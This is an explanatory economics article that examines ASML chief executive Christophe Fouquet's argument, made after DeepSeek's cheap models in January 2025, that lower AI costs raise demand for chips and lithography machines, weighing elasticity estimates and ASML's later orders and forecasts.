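# Christophe Fouquet on DeepSeek: does cheaper AI raise demand for compute?

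## What Fouquet said on 29 January 2025, and why he was asked

ASML is a Dutch company that makes the machines chip manufacturers use to print circuits onto silicon. On 29 January 2025 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued that cheaper artificial intelligence (AI) would be good for the company. He reasoned that lower costs would lead to more uses of AI, which would require more chips, and ASML supplies the companies that make them. Investors had taken the opposite view two days earlier, when shares in companies that supply AI chips fell steeply. A Chinese company, DeepSeek, had released AI models that seemed to match the best American ones at a small fraction of the cost. The disagreement is about demand for compute, the amount of calculation that AI chips perform, or can perform, to build and run models. If each task needs less compute, total demand may fall, or it may rise because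 people use AI for many more tasks.

### ASML's machines and who buys them

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns on a silicon wafer with light. A machine projects the pattern for one layer onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and other equipment then etches the pattern in or deposits material along it. An advanced chip goes through this process dozens of times. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometres and above, and print most layers of most chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and print the finest layers of advanced chips, including AI chips. ASML has competitors in DUV, but Lahiri (2025) pointed out in *ASML reports boost in full-year sales as it shares outlook for 2025* that it has none in EUV.

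ASML took in €8.3 billion from 44 EUV systems in 2024, or nearly €190 million each on average, and €12.8 billion from DUV (ASML, 2025). The newest EUV model, High NA, costs around $400 million, according to RTÉ's *ASML shrugs off DeepSeek worries, reports big influx of orders in Q4*.

ASML sells these machines to chipmakers, not to AI companies. Its biggest customer is the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the chips that Nvidia and the large software companies design. Samsung, Intel and the memory maker SK Hynix also buy from ASML. Nvidia sells AI chips to the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that run very large data centres. So a hyperscaler's decision to spend on AI affects ASML only after Nvidia has judged how many chips it can sell and TSMC has judged how much capacity to add.

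### DeepSeek's cheap models and the fall of 27 January

Building a model, which is called training, takes compute, and so does each use of the finished model, which is called inference. A company pays for training once per model, while its inference bill grows with use.

DeepSeek published a model called V3 in late December 2024 and a second one, R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. The cost figure that made the company famous, $5.576 million, is for V3. DeepSeek calculated it in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) by multiplying 2.788 million hours of work on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and trial experiments. It is also not what a company would pay to own a cluster of 2,048 such chips.

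Even so, the gap to other models was large. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, puts the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at an estimated $50–100 million, and rates R1's reasoning as level with that of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares chip hours, a cleaner measure because it leaves out prices. It reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on better chips, eleven times as many as V3, and performed about as well or worse.

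Most of the saving came from the design. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but DeepSeek divided much of the model into many small sub-networks, or "experts". Each token (a word or a piece of one) passes through a few experts and uses only 37 billion parameters. The calculation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters used, so V3 needs about an eighteenth of the calculation it would need if every token used all of them. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with less precise, 8-bit numbers, and compressed what the model keeps in memory while it writes, which makes inference cheaper too.

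The figures look sound, at least for the run they describe, though some people doubted them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) put V3's published dimensions into standard formulas for training cost and got about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its dollar estimate, $2.9 million, is lower because it assumes cheaper computation. DeepSeek's result still fit the known relation between compute and model size, at an economical point on it.

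Investors reasoned that if a model close to the best needs a tenth of the chips, the hyperscalers might not need to carry out their enormous chip-buying plans, and companies that sell chips or the machines for making them would sell fewer. On Monday 27 January, with DeepSeek's app at the top of Apple's US list of free downloads, Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value. NBC Los Angeles (2025) called it the biggest one-day drop for any company in US history. ASML lost more than $20 billion, according to a figure a Bloomberg reporter gave Fouquet two days later.

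The recovery fits this reading, since a reduced need for compute would help the companies that buy it and hurt those that sell it. Hogg (2025), in *ASML boss cites ‘Moore’s law’ for DeepSeek optimism as he warns investors*, reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google had made up most of their losses by Wednesday, as investors guessed that cheaper inputs would help them, while Nvidia's shares stayed depressed. The timing is harder to explain, because V3's training cost had been public for a month. Prices probably moved that Monday because of R1 and the sudden attention, more than because of any new fact about how many chips a model needs.

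ASML also looked exposed because it had named AI as the key driver of its industry's growth, at a time when demand for chips in phones, tablets and personal computers was sluggish. Lahiri quoted Russ Mould of the investment firm AJ Bell as saying that if generative AI becomes simpler and cheaper to develop, "it could be bad news for ASML".

### The answer to the Frankfurter Allgemeine

ASML had long since scheduled its fourth-quarter results for 29 January. It published them that morning with a recorded interview, and announced a press conference at its Veldhoven headquarters for 11:00 and an investor call for 15:00 (ASML, 2025). Neither Fouquet nor the finance chief, Roger Dassen, mentioned DeepSeek in the interview.

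At ASML's press conference, Fouquet raised the subject before anyone asked, though he didn't name DeepSeek. He told the journalists that they would have to get used to new competitors, and that in the chip industry, innovations that cut cost had always created more volume. Klaus Max Smolka of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* then asked the first question. He called DeepSeek the elephant in the room and asked how such technology would affect ASML, and whether it would endanger sales of the most advanced machines in particular.

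Fouquet told Smolka that ASML is no expert on AI models and that he had no strong opinion on how good DeepSeek's new one was. He said AI is held back because it uses too much power and costs too much for companies to put it into many applications. In his industry, he said, lower cost had always meant more volume, and he cited Moore's law, the chip industry's long record of cutting costs with each generation. He concluded that anyone who lowers the cost of AI helps ASML, because AI can then go into more applications, and "more application means more chips". He also expected more cases like DeepSeek, because the opportunity is so large that everyone will want a share of it, with the fiercest competition in software, where entry is easiest.

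Fouquet began with a disclaimer that he took no view on DeepSeek's model, so he claimed only that ASML gains if the cost of AI falls, by whatever means. That claim would stand even if DeepSeek had understated its costs. He also called falling costs good news for ASML "on the long term", a qualification that headlines tended to drop. He put no number on any step of the argument, and he didn't answer the second half of Smolka's question, which was about the most advanced machines. He replied about chips in general.

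When other reporters pursued the subject, Fouquet declined to draw any conclusion about export controls. The Bloomberg reporter asked whether Monday's fall was overblown, and Dassen answered that ASML does not second-guess the market, though he saw more and more analysts making Fouquet's argument. A Reuters reporter doubted that the argument was logical, and Fouquet responded by forecasting AI chips in phones, cars and robots.

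Fouquet made the same case more carefully that day in a CNBC interview, which NBC Los Angeles also carried, saying that a lower cost of AI "could mean more applications". He said the hyperscalers were spending heavily on research and development and wanted to continue, and that he saw no sign of a slowdown in demand for AI chips. He also said ASML's customers had not asked the company how DeepSeek would affect that demand.

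Neither observation is strong evidence. Hyperscalers do not buy from ASML, so Fouquet was describing the plans of companies three steps down the supply chain. The customers' silence had lasted only two days since the crash, and a manufacturer that wanted to know how many AI chips the world would need would more naturally ask Nvidia than ASML. Michael Roeg, an analyst at the bank Degroof Petercam, made a similar point about ASML's results, telling RTÉ that the company is "too far from the fire" and that the answer would have to come from Nvidia and the operators of large data centres.

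The exchange with the journalists appears to have taken place at the press conference, though some reports place it on the investor call. Hogg, for instance, writes that Fouquet warned of more elephants during the question session of the "earnings call". But Hogg's article is timed at 7:40 a.m. in New York (13:40 in Veldhoven), eighty minutes before that call opened. ASML's results page, *Q4 2024 and full-year financial results* (2025), also lists the press conference and the call as separate recordings.

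DeepSeek came up by name once on the call, when François-Xavier Bouvignies of UBS said he would not ask about its effect on demand for AI and asked about iPhones instead. Chris Caso of Wolfe Research came closest to the subject when he asked whether concerns about AI might push ASML's 2025 sales to the low end of its forecast. Fouquet replied by talking about customers who postpone deliveries and about geopolitics. The slip matters a little because a reader who believes it will assume that the analysts who model ASML's sales had tested the argument, when none of them asked about it on the call.

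### What ASML had argued in November

Fouquet's argument predated the fall in the market. He reminded the press conference that ASML had already explained in November that AI's cost must come down if AI is to succeed, and his slides from that month support this. In *Global market trends Industry & ASML's technology roadmap ESG*, presented at the company's Investor Day on 14 November 2024, Fouquet (2024) told shareholders that the industry would need "major innovations" to deal with AI's cost and power use. His example was Aurora, an American supercomputer with some 85,000 processors that cost about $500 million and draws 60 megawatts.

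In November, however, Fouquet expected the savings to come from better chips. Bits&Chips' *ASML's 2030 sales forecast is built on shaky foundations* quotes him as saying that customers were eager for the coming generation of 2-nanometre chips "because that's the only way to address cost and power consumption". If the savings come that way, cheaper AI almost necessarily means more lithography, since chipmakers need ASML's most advanced machines to make those chips. DeepSeek cut its costs mainly with better model design and software on existing chips, which required no new machines. Before DeepSeek, Fouquet held that AI's cost must fall. The November slides do not establish the broader claim that *any* fall in cost is good for ASML, including one that comes from needing fewer chips.

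### Orders from before the release

ASML's orders probably did more to persuade investors that Wednesday than Fouquet's argument did. The company reported bookings, or machine orders accepted during the period, of €7.1 billion for the fourth quarter of 2024. Analysts had expected €3.99 billion, and bookings in the previous quarter were only €2.6 billion. EUV machines made up €3.0 billion of the total. The backlog of machines ordered but not yet delivered was about €36 billion, more than a year and a half of machine sales at the 2024 rate. ASML's shares rose 11 per cent in early trading, and Lahiri quoted an analyst at the investment manager Quilter Cheviot who found the results reassuring after the turmoil over DeepSeek.

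These figures provide almost no evidence for Fouquet's claim. The quarter closed on 31 December, twenty days before R1 came out and nearly four weeks before the crash. V3 came out in the quarter's last days, but no manufacturer rethinks an order for machines at €190 million each in a few days over the holidays. The orders reflect what chipmakers had planned when AI was still expensive. ASML's 2025 sales forecast of €30–35 billion dated from October, and the company repeated it unchanged.

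Dassen stressed in ASML's recorded interview that bookings are also a poor gauge of demand from one quarter to the next. He called them "lumpy" because a few customers place very large orders and a strong quarter often follows a weak one. For 2024 as a whole, bookings fell from €20.0 billion to €18.9 billion. A backlog does not fully commit customers either. Fouquet acknowledged on the investor call that some had postponed a good deal of capacity in 2024 and that more might do so.

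Mould thought ASML's optimism was reasonable for 2025, because its customers had probably already allocated most of that year's spending, and expected any change in demand to show in 2026 and beyond. ASML's lead times are consistent with this. An analyst on the call said they were typically eighteen months for EUV, and Dassen agreed with another analyst that orders for 2026 should arrive over the first two quarters of 2025. Those would be the first orders chipmakers placed knowing what DeepSeek had done.

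## When cheaper AI raises demand for compute, and when it lowers it

At ASML's press conference, Reuters reporter Toby Sterling found a gap in Fouquet's logic. He asked whether ASML could welcome falling prices and also count on huge demand for AI chips, and suggested that for ASML "maybe it's a wash". The extra use might only cancel out the saving in chips. Dassen answered that this was a classic case of microeconomics, "where it's all about price sensitivity". He said technology had always proved very price sensitive, so extra demand more than made up for a fall in cost.

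Dassen was right that the answer depends on how sensitive demand is to price, but he gave no figure for AI. The argument that cheaper AI raises demand for compute fails if demand is only moderately sensitive.

### Jevons and the rebound effect

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient coal engines had increased coal consumption, because they made coal more attractive to buy and opened up new uses for it. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill et al., 2025) applies the same idea to computing, as did many journalists in the week of the DeepSeek crash. The press, not Fouquet, attached Jevons's name to the argument. Hogg, for example, quoted a colleague at Fortune, Jeremy Kahn, who wrote that total demand for computing power might "skyrocket" even as each calculation needed far less of it.

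The rebound effect is the share of an efficiency saving that is lost to extra use. Suppose a driver buys a car that burns half as much fuel per kilometre. If she drives as far as before, she saves 50 per cent of her fuel. If she drives 20 per cent further because driving is cheaper, she saves only 40 per cent, so the rebound is 20 per cent of the possible saving. The Jevons paradox is a rebound above 100 per cent, which would require her to drive more than twice as far as before.

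So Fouquet's argument holds only if AI use grows by a larger factor than compute per use shrinks. It isn't enough for cheaper AI to be used more, which is true of almost anything that gets cheaper.

### The condition on elasticity

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. If ε is the same at every price, the use of AI is

Q = A·p^(−ε)

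Here p is the price of a unit of useful output, say an answer of a given quality, and A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as what the models can do and how many people know about them. Suppose that competition keeps the price equal to the cost of the compute. Then p = c/η, where c is the cost of a unit of compute and η is the useful output that a unit of compute yields. DeepSeek's better model design raised η. The compute used is total output divided by output per unit:

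C = Q/η = A·c^(−ε)·η^(ε−1)

Efficiency pulls in two directions here. It makes AI cheaper, which multiplies use by η^ε, and it cuts the compute behind each use, which divides the total by η. Compute therefore rises with efficiency only if ε is above 1. A tenfold gain in efficiency would have these effects:

| Elasticity | Use of AI | Compute used | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as much | half as much | about 45% |
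| 1.0 | 10 times as much | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | twice as much | about 210% |

Sterling's "wash" is the middle row. The top row is uncomfortable for ASML because people use AI five times as much and observers report a boom, but the world needs only half as many chips. Spending on compute changes in the same proportion as chip demand, since a unit of compute costs the same as before.

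In practice, the elasticity threshold is probably higher than 1. A seller with few rivals can keep part of the saving as profit. A company that builds AI into a product also pays for programmers, data and people who check the output, and DeepSeek made none of these cheaper. If a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the full price only to about a third of what it was, the elasticity has to exceed 2 before compute use rises.

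### Moore's law as a precedent

Fouquet's comparison with Moore's law sets DeepSeek's leaner models beside savings that came from better chips. For the number of silicon wafers, the difference between the two disappears. Let k be the compute that the chips from one wafer provide and w the cost of the wafer. A unit of compute then costs w/k, and the number of wafers needed is

C/k = A·w^(−ε)·(kη)^(ε−1)

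Chip quality k and model efficiency η appear only as a product, so a chip that does twice the work has the same effect on wafer demand as a model that needs half the work. Either one raises demand only if ε is above 1. If decades of better chips increased the demand for wafers, the same argument should be taken seriously for more efficient models. Advanced chips also take more lithography per wafer than old ones, which matters for ASML's sales but not for this comparison.

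The chip industry's history favours Fouquet, but it doesn't show how much of the industry's growth came from falling cost. The cost of a given amount of computing fell for decades, and the industry grew. Fouquet showed the journalists a slide on which the combined operating profit of companies in the chip business had risen by more than 13 per cent a year for many years. An elasticity above 1 would produce that pattern, but so would growth in A. A certainly grew in those decades, because the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone arrived and the world became richer. Even if the elasticity for chips was above 1, the elasticity for AI may not be.

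The formula also leaves out timing. A better chip saves money only for those who buy it, so the saving comes with a sale. A more efficient model runs on chips that the hyperscalers already own and immediately frees some of their capacity. If the elasticity of use were only 0.3 in the first year, a tenfold efficiency gain would leave the hyperscalers needing a fifth as much compute as before, if nothing else changed. If the elasticity rose to 1.3 over the following years, they would need twice as much as at the start. Chip orders could therefore fall well before they rose. Fouquet's qualification, "on the long term", allows for this, but a shareholder in January 2025 had good reason to care about the short term too.

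### Estimates from a marketplace for models

Two groups of researchers have estimated how language model use varies with price. Both used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to several hundred models from many companies. Their estimates differ widely because they compared different things.

Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, plotted each model's total use against the price customers actually paid per million tokens. On average, models priced 10 per cent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, which would mean an elasticity of about 0.06. If that elasticity held, a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the demand for compute by nearly nine tenths.

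It should not be taken literally, because expensive models are usually better. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and developers used it about one and a half times as much. They were paying for quality, and the comparison doesn't show what they would have done if Anthropic had halved its price. Aubakirova and colleagues say they did not analyse causality. They also see some evidence of the Jevons paradox in the cheapest of the popular models, whose total tokens rose sharply as their price fell. But tokens measure use, and the top row of the table shows that use can rise sharply while compute falls.

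Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, dealt with the problem of quality more carefully. Anyone may run an open model such as DeepSeek's, so several hosting companies often sell the same model at different prices. The researchers used 32,539 daily observations, each for one model at one host, to estimate how the number of tokens varied with the price, allowing for speed, delay and the length of text the host accepts. Comparing all models on the same date gave an elasticity of 0.55, which they regard as biased for the reason just given. Comparing hosts of the same model gave 1.08. Their preferred estimate, 1.11, also allows for lasting differences between hosts and daily swings in each model's popularity.

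An elasticity of 1.11 is just above 1, which would support Fouquet, but the estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5 and covers every row of the table. The estimate also counts customers who switch between hosts of the same model when one cuts its price, and they add nothing to the total use of AI. Some of this switching is automatic, because OpenRouter's software considers price when it chooses a host for users who have not picked one. The elasticity of the whole market should therefore be smaller than 1.11, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results go against the Jevons paradox in the short run.

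That is the best direct evidence, and it counts against Dassen's claim that demand more than compensates. But it covers a narrow part of the market. Open models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, and the data exclude people who use a chatbot on a monthly subscription, for whom one more question usually costs nothing. Most importantly, the estimate measures how developers react to a price within days. Demirer and colleagues allow that the response could be larger over years, since firms take time to decide whether to use language models and how much.

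Other findings in the same paper suggest where a slower response might come from. The lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet in 2025 the average price developers paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens and fluctuated between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Developers used much of the gain to move to better models. On a 0-to-1 index of ability, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year. If prices roughly follow the compute behind each token, the average token needed about as much compute as before, and total compute grew with the number of tokens. An estimate based on daily changes in one model's price can't capture this, because developers were switching models.

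### Agents and long reasoning

DeepSeek's R1 shows how a cheap model can use more compute. It costs little per token, but its step-by-step reasoning takes many more tokens per question than an immediate answer would. Token use multiplies again with agents, which are programs in which a model plans a task, uses tools and checks its results over many steps.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models how companies that sell AI applications respond when the price of inference falls. In the model, they serve more customers and also redesign their agents to reason for longer, keep more text in memory and call on more tools, all of which use more compute per task. The elasticity of demand for AI work is therefore the sum of two elasticities, one for the number of tasks and one for the work per task. If these were 0.7 and 0.4, a tenfold gain in efficiency would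 lead people to give AI five times as many tasks, each with two and a half times as much work. Demand for compute would rise by about a quarter, though neither increase alone would have been enough to raise it.

Zhang and Zhang show that demand in their model is elastic enough for the Jevons paradox. The result depends on how much companies gain from more elaborate agents, which is an empirical question. Their computer simulation contains the same mechanisms as the theory, so it doesn't test the theory independently. Still, they identify a response that the OpenRouter estimates would largely miss, because companies don't redesign products over a brief price difference between hosts.

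It is hard to know how much of the growth in agents and reasoning is due to falling prices. Models also became good enough to do work that they could not do before at any price, which is an increase in A. Suppose efficiency rises tenfold, the true elasticity is 0.7, and new abilities double demand at every price. Use would rise tenfold and compute would stay the same, so an observer who ignored the new abilities would estimate the elasticity at 1. ASML sells as many machines whichever caused the growth, but Fouquet claimed that cheaper AI is good for ASML, and growth that would have happened at the old prices does not support that claim.

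All this concerns inference. Demand for training compute depends on what AI companies do when they can build the same model with less compute, and here competition matters more than price. Zhang and Zhang assume that a model's commercial value depends on how it compares with its rivals, so a model loses value when its rivals improve, even if it is as good as before. If a company uses a published technique like DeepSeek's to cut its training spending, its rivals may use the same technique to build a better model. This is a good reason to expect AI companies not to cut their training budgets, but a weaker reason to expect them to buy more chips, because an improvement that every company shares doesn't change how their models compare.

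### Whether demand has a ceiling

Energy research is the main reason to doubt that rebounds above 100 per cent are common. Studies of cars, heating and household appliances mostly find rebounds well below that level. Fuel is only part of the cost of a journey, drivers have limited time, and people don't usually heat an already warm house further because the boiler is efficient.

Wiesner and colleagues accept that similar limits long held back the demand for computing. Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computation done by the world's data centres grew by 550 per cent, but their electricity use grew by only about 6 per cent. They say electricity use stayed nearly flat because efficiency improved steadily and most uses of computing eventually reached the limits of their market or of human attention.

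In the same figures, the size of the rebound depends on how much of the extra computation was caused by efficiency. Electricity per computation fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. If efficiency had caused all of the extra computation, the rebound would have been about 107 per cent, a mild Jevons paradox. If cloud computing and video streaming would have spread anyway, the rebound was much smaller. The world total also does not show how much electricity use grew at the largest companies. *Carbon Connect* (Lee, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) reports that use at Google, Meta and Microsoft rose by 25 per cent a year from 2015 to 2021.

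Wiesner and colleagues think reasoning AI will break the old pattern. A person can watch only so much video, but a reasoning model keeps improving as it gets more compute, in training and in use, so its users' demand for compute has no natural limit. Even if hardware became ten times as efficient and software a thousand times, they expect companies to put the gains into deeper reasoning and wider use.

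They may well be right that there is no ceiling, but cheaper AI could still leave demand for compute unchanged. They also say that reasoning models improve with exponential increases in compute, which means that each further step takes a multiple of the compute used for the one before. A buyer might value every doubling of the reasoning behind an answer equally. She never has enough and always buys more when the price falls, but the best amount for her is inversely proportional to the price. If the price halves, she buys twice as much reasoning and spends the same as before. Her elasticity is 1, so a more efficient model leaves her use of compute unchanged, as in Sterling's wash.

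For compute demand to rise, extra reasoning has to become more valuable as it accumulates, at least over some range. That could happen with agents. An agent that completes a day's work without supervision is worth far more than one that gets nine tenths of the way and leaves a person to find the mistake, so a modest gain in reliability might open up a large new use. Neither of the OpenRouter studies measured how many tasks have a threshold of this kind, or how many of those a lower price would make practical.

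## From more AI use to more lithography machines

Fouquet's answer to Sterling was more specific than Dassen's. He said at ASML's press conference that most AI sales went to hyperscalers' servers and involved a fairly small number of chips. The hyperscalers were spending on research, he said, and the applications that would earn the money back had not yet appeared. He expected those applications to run on phones, PCs, cars, industrial equipment and robots, and ASML's demand to therefore come "more from the use of AI than the research on AI". Before that could happen, an AI chip would have to cost a fraction of what a hyperscaler can pay. In the transcript he says "You cannot afford 25,000 chips on your phone", but he almost certainly meant one chip costing $25,000, roughly the price of an Nvidia data-centre chip.

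He thought this would most likely happen in the second half of the decade, though he admitted ASML didn't know exactly when or how. He said that if costs did not fall, the industry might keep selling a small volume of very expensive chips.

### Why devices would need so much silicon

This reply does not depend on how today's users react to a lower price, because Fouquet expected a new kind of product to appear once the chip was cheap enough. Devices would use silicon far less efficiently than data centres do, because a phone's chip mostly sits idle while a data-centre chip works for one customer after another. Someone who uses AI for half an hour a day keeps the phone's AI circuits busy 2 per cent of the time. A data-centre chip that is busy half the time does 24 times as much work with the same silicon. If people moved their AI use from data centres to phones, chipmakers would have to print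 many more wafers even with no increase in AI use.

Running AI on phones could require a lot of extra silicon. Phone makers sell about 1.2 billion phones a year. If each phone had an extra 20 square millimetres of silicon for AI, perhaps a fifth of the area of its main chip, the total area would equal that of 30 million data-centre chips of 800 square millimetres each, close to the largest size a lithography machine can print.

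But a cheaper model does not by itself put new chips in phones. People used DeepSeek's app on phones they already owned, because the model ran in data centres. V3 could hardly have run anywhere else. Each token passes through only a few of the model's experts, but the machine has to hold all of them in memory. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, more than forty times the memory of a well-equipped phone. DeepSeek had mainly reduced the amount of computation, but phones are also limited by memory. Fouquet's forecast depended on much smaller models or much cheaper chips, neither of which V3 provided.

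### From chips to machines

Demand for more AI chips leads to orders for more lithography machines only if chipmakers run out of capacity to make the chips. In January 2025 some had spare capacity. RTÉ reported that TSMC and SK Hynix were investing more because of AI, while Intel and Samsung struggled. A chipmaker can use idle production lines before ordering new machines, if those lines are advanced enough for the chip. But Intel's idle lines were little help to Nvidia, because moving a chip design to another manufacturer takes years.

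In January 2026, Fouquet gave a reason to expect AI to need many more wafers. According to the transcript in AllMind's *Q4 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call*, he said that Moore's law doubles the number of transistors on a chip every two years, while the most advanced AI products now require sixteen times as many. If smaller transistors provide a factor of two, the remaining factor of eight has to come from more silicon. He gave the example of Nvidia, whose current Blackwell system takes about two and a half wafers and whose Rubin product for 2027 will take ten. He concluded that Nvidia would need four times as many wafers to supply the same product.

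That conclusion is too strong, because the larger system isn't the same product as the smaller one. A system with four times the silicon should do at least four times the work, so a hyperscaler that wants a given amount of compute can buy fewer systems. Nvidia's demand for wafers quadruples only if its customers buy as many large systems as they bought small ones, which Fouquet assumes in his example.

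Each wafer then goes through the lithography machines many times. Fouquet said in January 2026 that ASML's main customers were printing more layers with EUV, which raises ASML's income per wafer. The total number of exposures may not rise, because one EUV exposure can replace several DUV exposures, but ASML gains from the switch because EUV machines cost much more. He also expected AI to help DUV, the older technology, because AI needs data from sensors, which chipmakers print with DUV. ASML's 2025 results don't show this yet. EUV sales rose by 39 per cent and DUV sales fell by 6 per cent, though Dassen attributed most of the fall to China.

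How many machines a chipmaker needs for a given type of exposure is then a matter of arithmetic:

M = W·L / (r·h)

W is the number of wafers per year, L the number of exposures each wafer needs on that type of machine, r the number of wafers the machine handles per hour, and h the hours it runs per year. ASML's newest standard EUV machine raised r from 160 to 220. Suppose a factory processes a million wafers a year, each with 20 EUV exposures, and each machine runs for 7,000 hours. The factory would need 18 older machines or 13 newer ones.

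So ASML's own engineering reduces the number of machines that a given amount of AI requires. It reduces ASML's revenue much less, because the company raised the price roughly in line with the extra output. ASML also sells upgrades that speed up machines already in use, so some of the demand for chips brings it revenue without an order for a machine. Dassen said in January 2026 that chipmakers were buying as many upgrades as they could while they waited for new factories, since nothing else added capacity as fast. ASML's income from service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

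### Doubts on the day

Sara Russo, an analyst at Bernstein, agreed with Fouquet but pointed out that the effect would have to pass through several stages before reaching ASML. Roeg's remark that ASML is "too far from the fire" raises a more serious doubt because it concerns what Fouquet could know. If the hyperscalers had decided on 28 January to buy fewer chips, ASML might have been among the last to find out.

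Mould's warning about 2026 and beyond, which Lahiri reported, gives some reason to doubt Fouquet's forecast about devices in particular. Mould was worried about weak sales of chips for phones and PCs, which were among the products Fouquet expected to bring the volume.

ASML also stood to gain if people believed him. Its shares had just fallen sharply, and it sells more machines when chipmakers are confident enough to build factories. That is a reason to check his claim against other evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Within six months, he had also shown he was willing to disappoint investors.

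### From doubt to a shortage of machines

ASML's first orders after DeepSeek's release don't clearly show whether cheaper AI raises demand for its machines. Bookings were €5.54 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable, and ASML (2025) reported €5.4 billion for the third. Third-quarter bookings were twice those of a year earlier, but that earlier quarter had been unusually weak. They were about 15 per cent above the 2024 quarterly average of €4.7 billion.

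In July 2025 Fouquet withdrew his forecast that sales would grow in 2026, and the shares fell 11 per cent. The Edge Singapore reported that he blamed trade disputes and global tensions. Three months later he spoke of AI investment spreading to more customers, and ASML ruled out a fall in sales in 2026. It then raised its forecast every quarter:

| Date | ASML's outlook for its 2026 sales |
|---|---|
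| July 2025 | Growth no longer certain |
| October 2025 | No lower than in 2025 |
| January 2026 | €34–39 billion |
| April 2026 | €36–40 billion |
| July 2026 | €43–45 billion |
| October 2026 | €44–45 billion |

Sales were €32.7 billion in 2025, so the latest forecast implies growth of 35 to 38 per cent. It also puts ASML within the €44–60 billion range the company had given for 2030.

Fouquet explained the turn in January 2026. He said it had frustrated ASML to hear repeated announcements of AI investment that were "not yet translating into capacity addition" at its customers. In the last three months of 2025, chipmakers came to believe that demand for AI would last and began to plan new capacity. So the hyperscalers' enthusiasm did pass through the stages Russo described, but it took most of a year.

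By then demand was growing faster than ASML could build machines. In April ASML (2026) had still expected sales of €40 billion at most. In July ASML (2026) announced that in 2027 it would raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by 30 per cent, from about 65 a year to about 85, and for the most advanced DUV machines from about 130 to about 170. It was considering another 30 per cent increase for 2028. In October Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported that even this would not be enough. Third-quarter sales reached a record €11.7 billion, and some customers were asking to order machines for 2029 and 2030. Building more assembly halls would not be enough to raise output, because ASML's EUV machines depend on some 200 main suppliers, according to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026).

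Customers who expect a shortage have a reason to reserve machines early, and some may reserve more than they will need. ASML also stopped publishing its bookings in 2026, so outsiders can no longer check its descriptions of demand against order figures. But the shipments are real. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and could make about 65 of the standard kind in 2026. The newer machines are also faster, so the EUV capacity it can deliver in a year has nearly doubled.

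### Data centres before devices

The growth came through data centres. In June 2026 Fouquet told Bloomberg that chipmakers had been slow to respond to the AI companies and now had a long way to catch up, "and that's only for the infrastructure, and then the applications will come" (quoted in Zafar, 2026, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*). Nearly a year and a half after the press conference, he still described the applications as yet to come.

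The hyperscalers' spending fits this. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* lists plans that add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026, 80 per cent more than in 2025.

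Fouquet gave his forecast about devices until the end of the decade, so it hasn't failed yet. Some projects fit the forecast. Elon Musk plans a very large chip factory, Terafab, partly to supply Tesla's robots and other devices, though Zafar reports that it is also meant for data centres in space. Fouquet has since also described a longer timescale, saying in September 2026 that "we're only seeing the tip of the iceberg" and that AI's effect on society and industry would take 10 to 15 years.

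However, he was wrong about what would happen in the meantime. He had told Sterling that volume would stay small as long as the industry sold a few very expensive chips to hyperscalers. Those chips were enough to bring ASML into its 2030 range four years early. He probably went wrong by counting chips. The amount of lithography needed depends on the wafer area printed and the number of layers, and one data-centre chip of 800 square millimetres covers as much of a wafer as eight phone chips of 100 square millimetres each. AI servers also need a lot of advanced memory, which requires more wafers.

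He may still have been right that AI use would matter more than research. Data centres can both serve users and train models, and neither ASML's sales figures nor the hyperscalers' budgets separate the two. He was wrong to assume that wide use would require a new chip in each user's device.

### How much cheaper models contributed

Fouquet gives lower costs little credit for the boom. In January 2026 he cited customers' confidence that demand would last, and competition among them, saying that for many chipmakers capacity would mean market share that year. In ASML's July release he cited AI investment and "continued progress in AI technologies". These would be reasons to buy machines even if AI had never become cheaper. He had argued a year earlier that costs must fall before volume could grow, but he did not attribute the growth to lower costs when it came.

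The timing doesn't show whether cheaper AI raised demand for chips. If DeepSeek's release had raised it straight away, ASML would probably not have had doubts about growth six months later. But trade disputes were also weighing on the forecast, and cheaper models could well take a year to affect a maker of lithography machines. A surge in late 2025 is consistent with Fouquet's argument if there was a long delay. It is also consistent with models having improved enough for investors to pay for more data centres, whatever the price of using the models.

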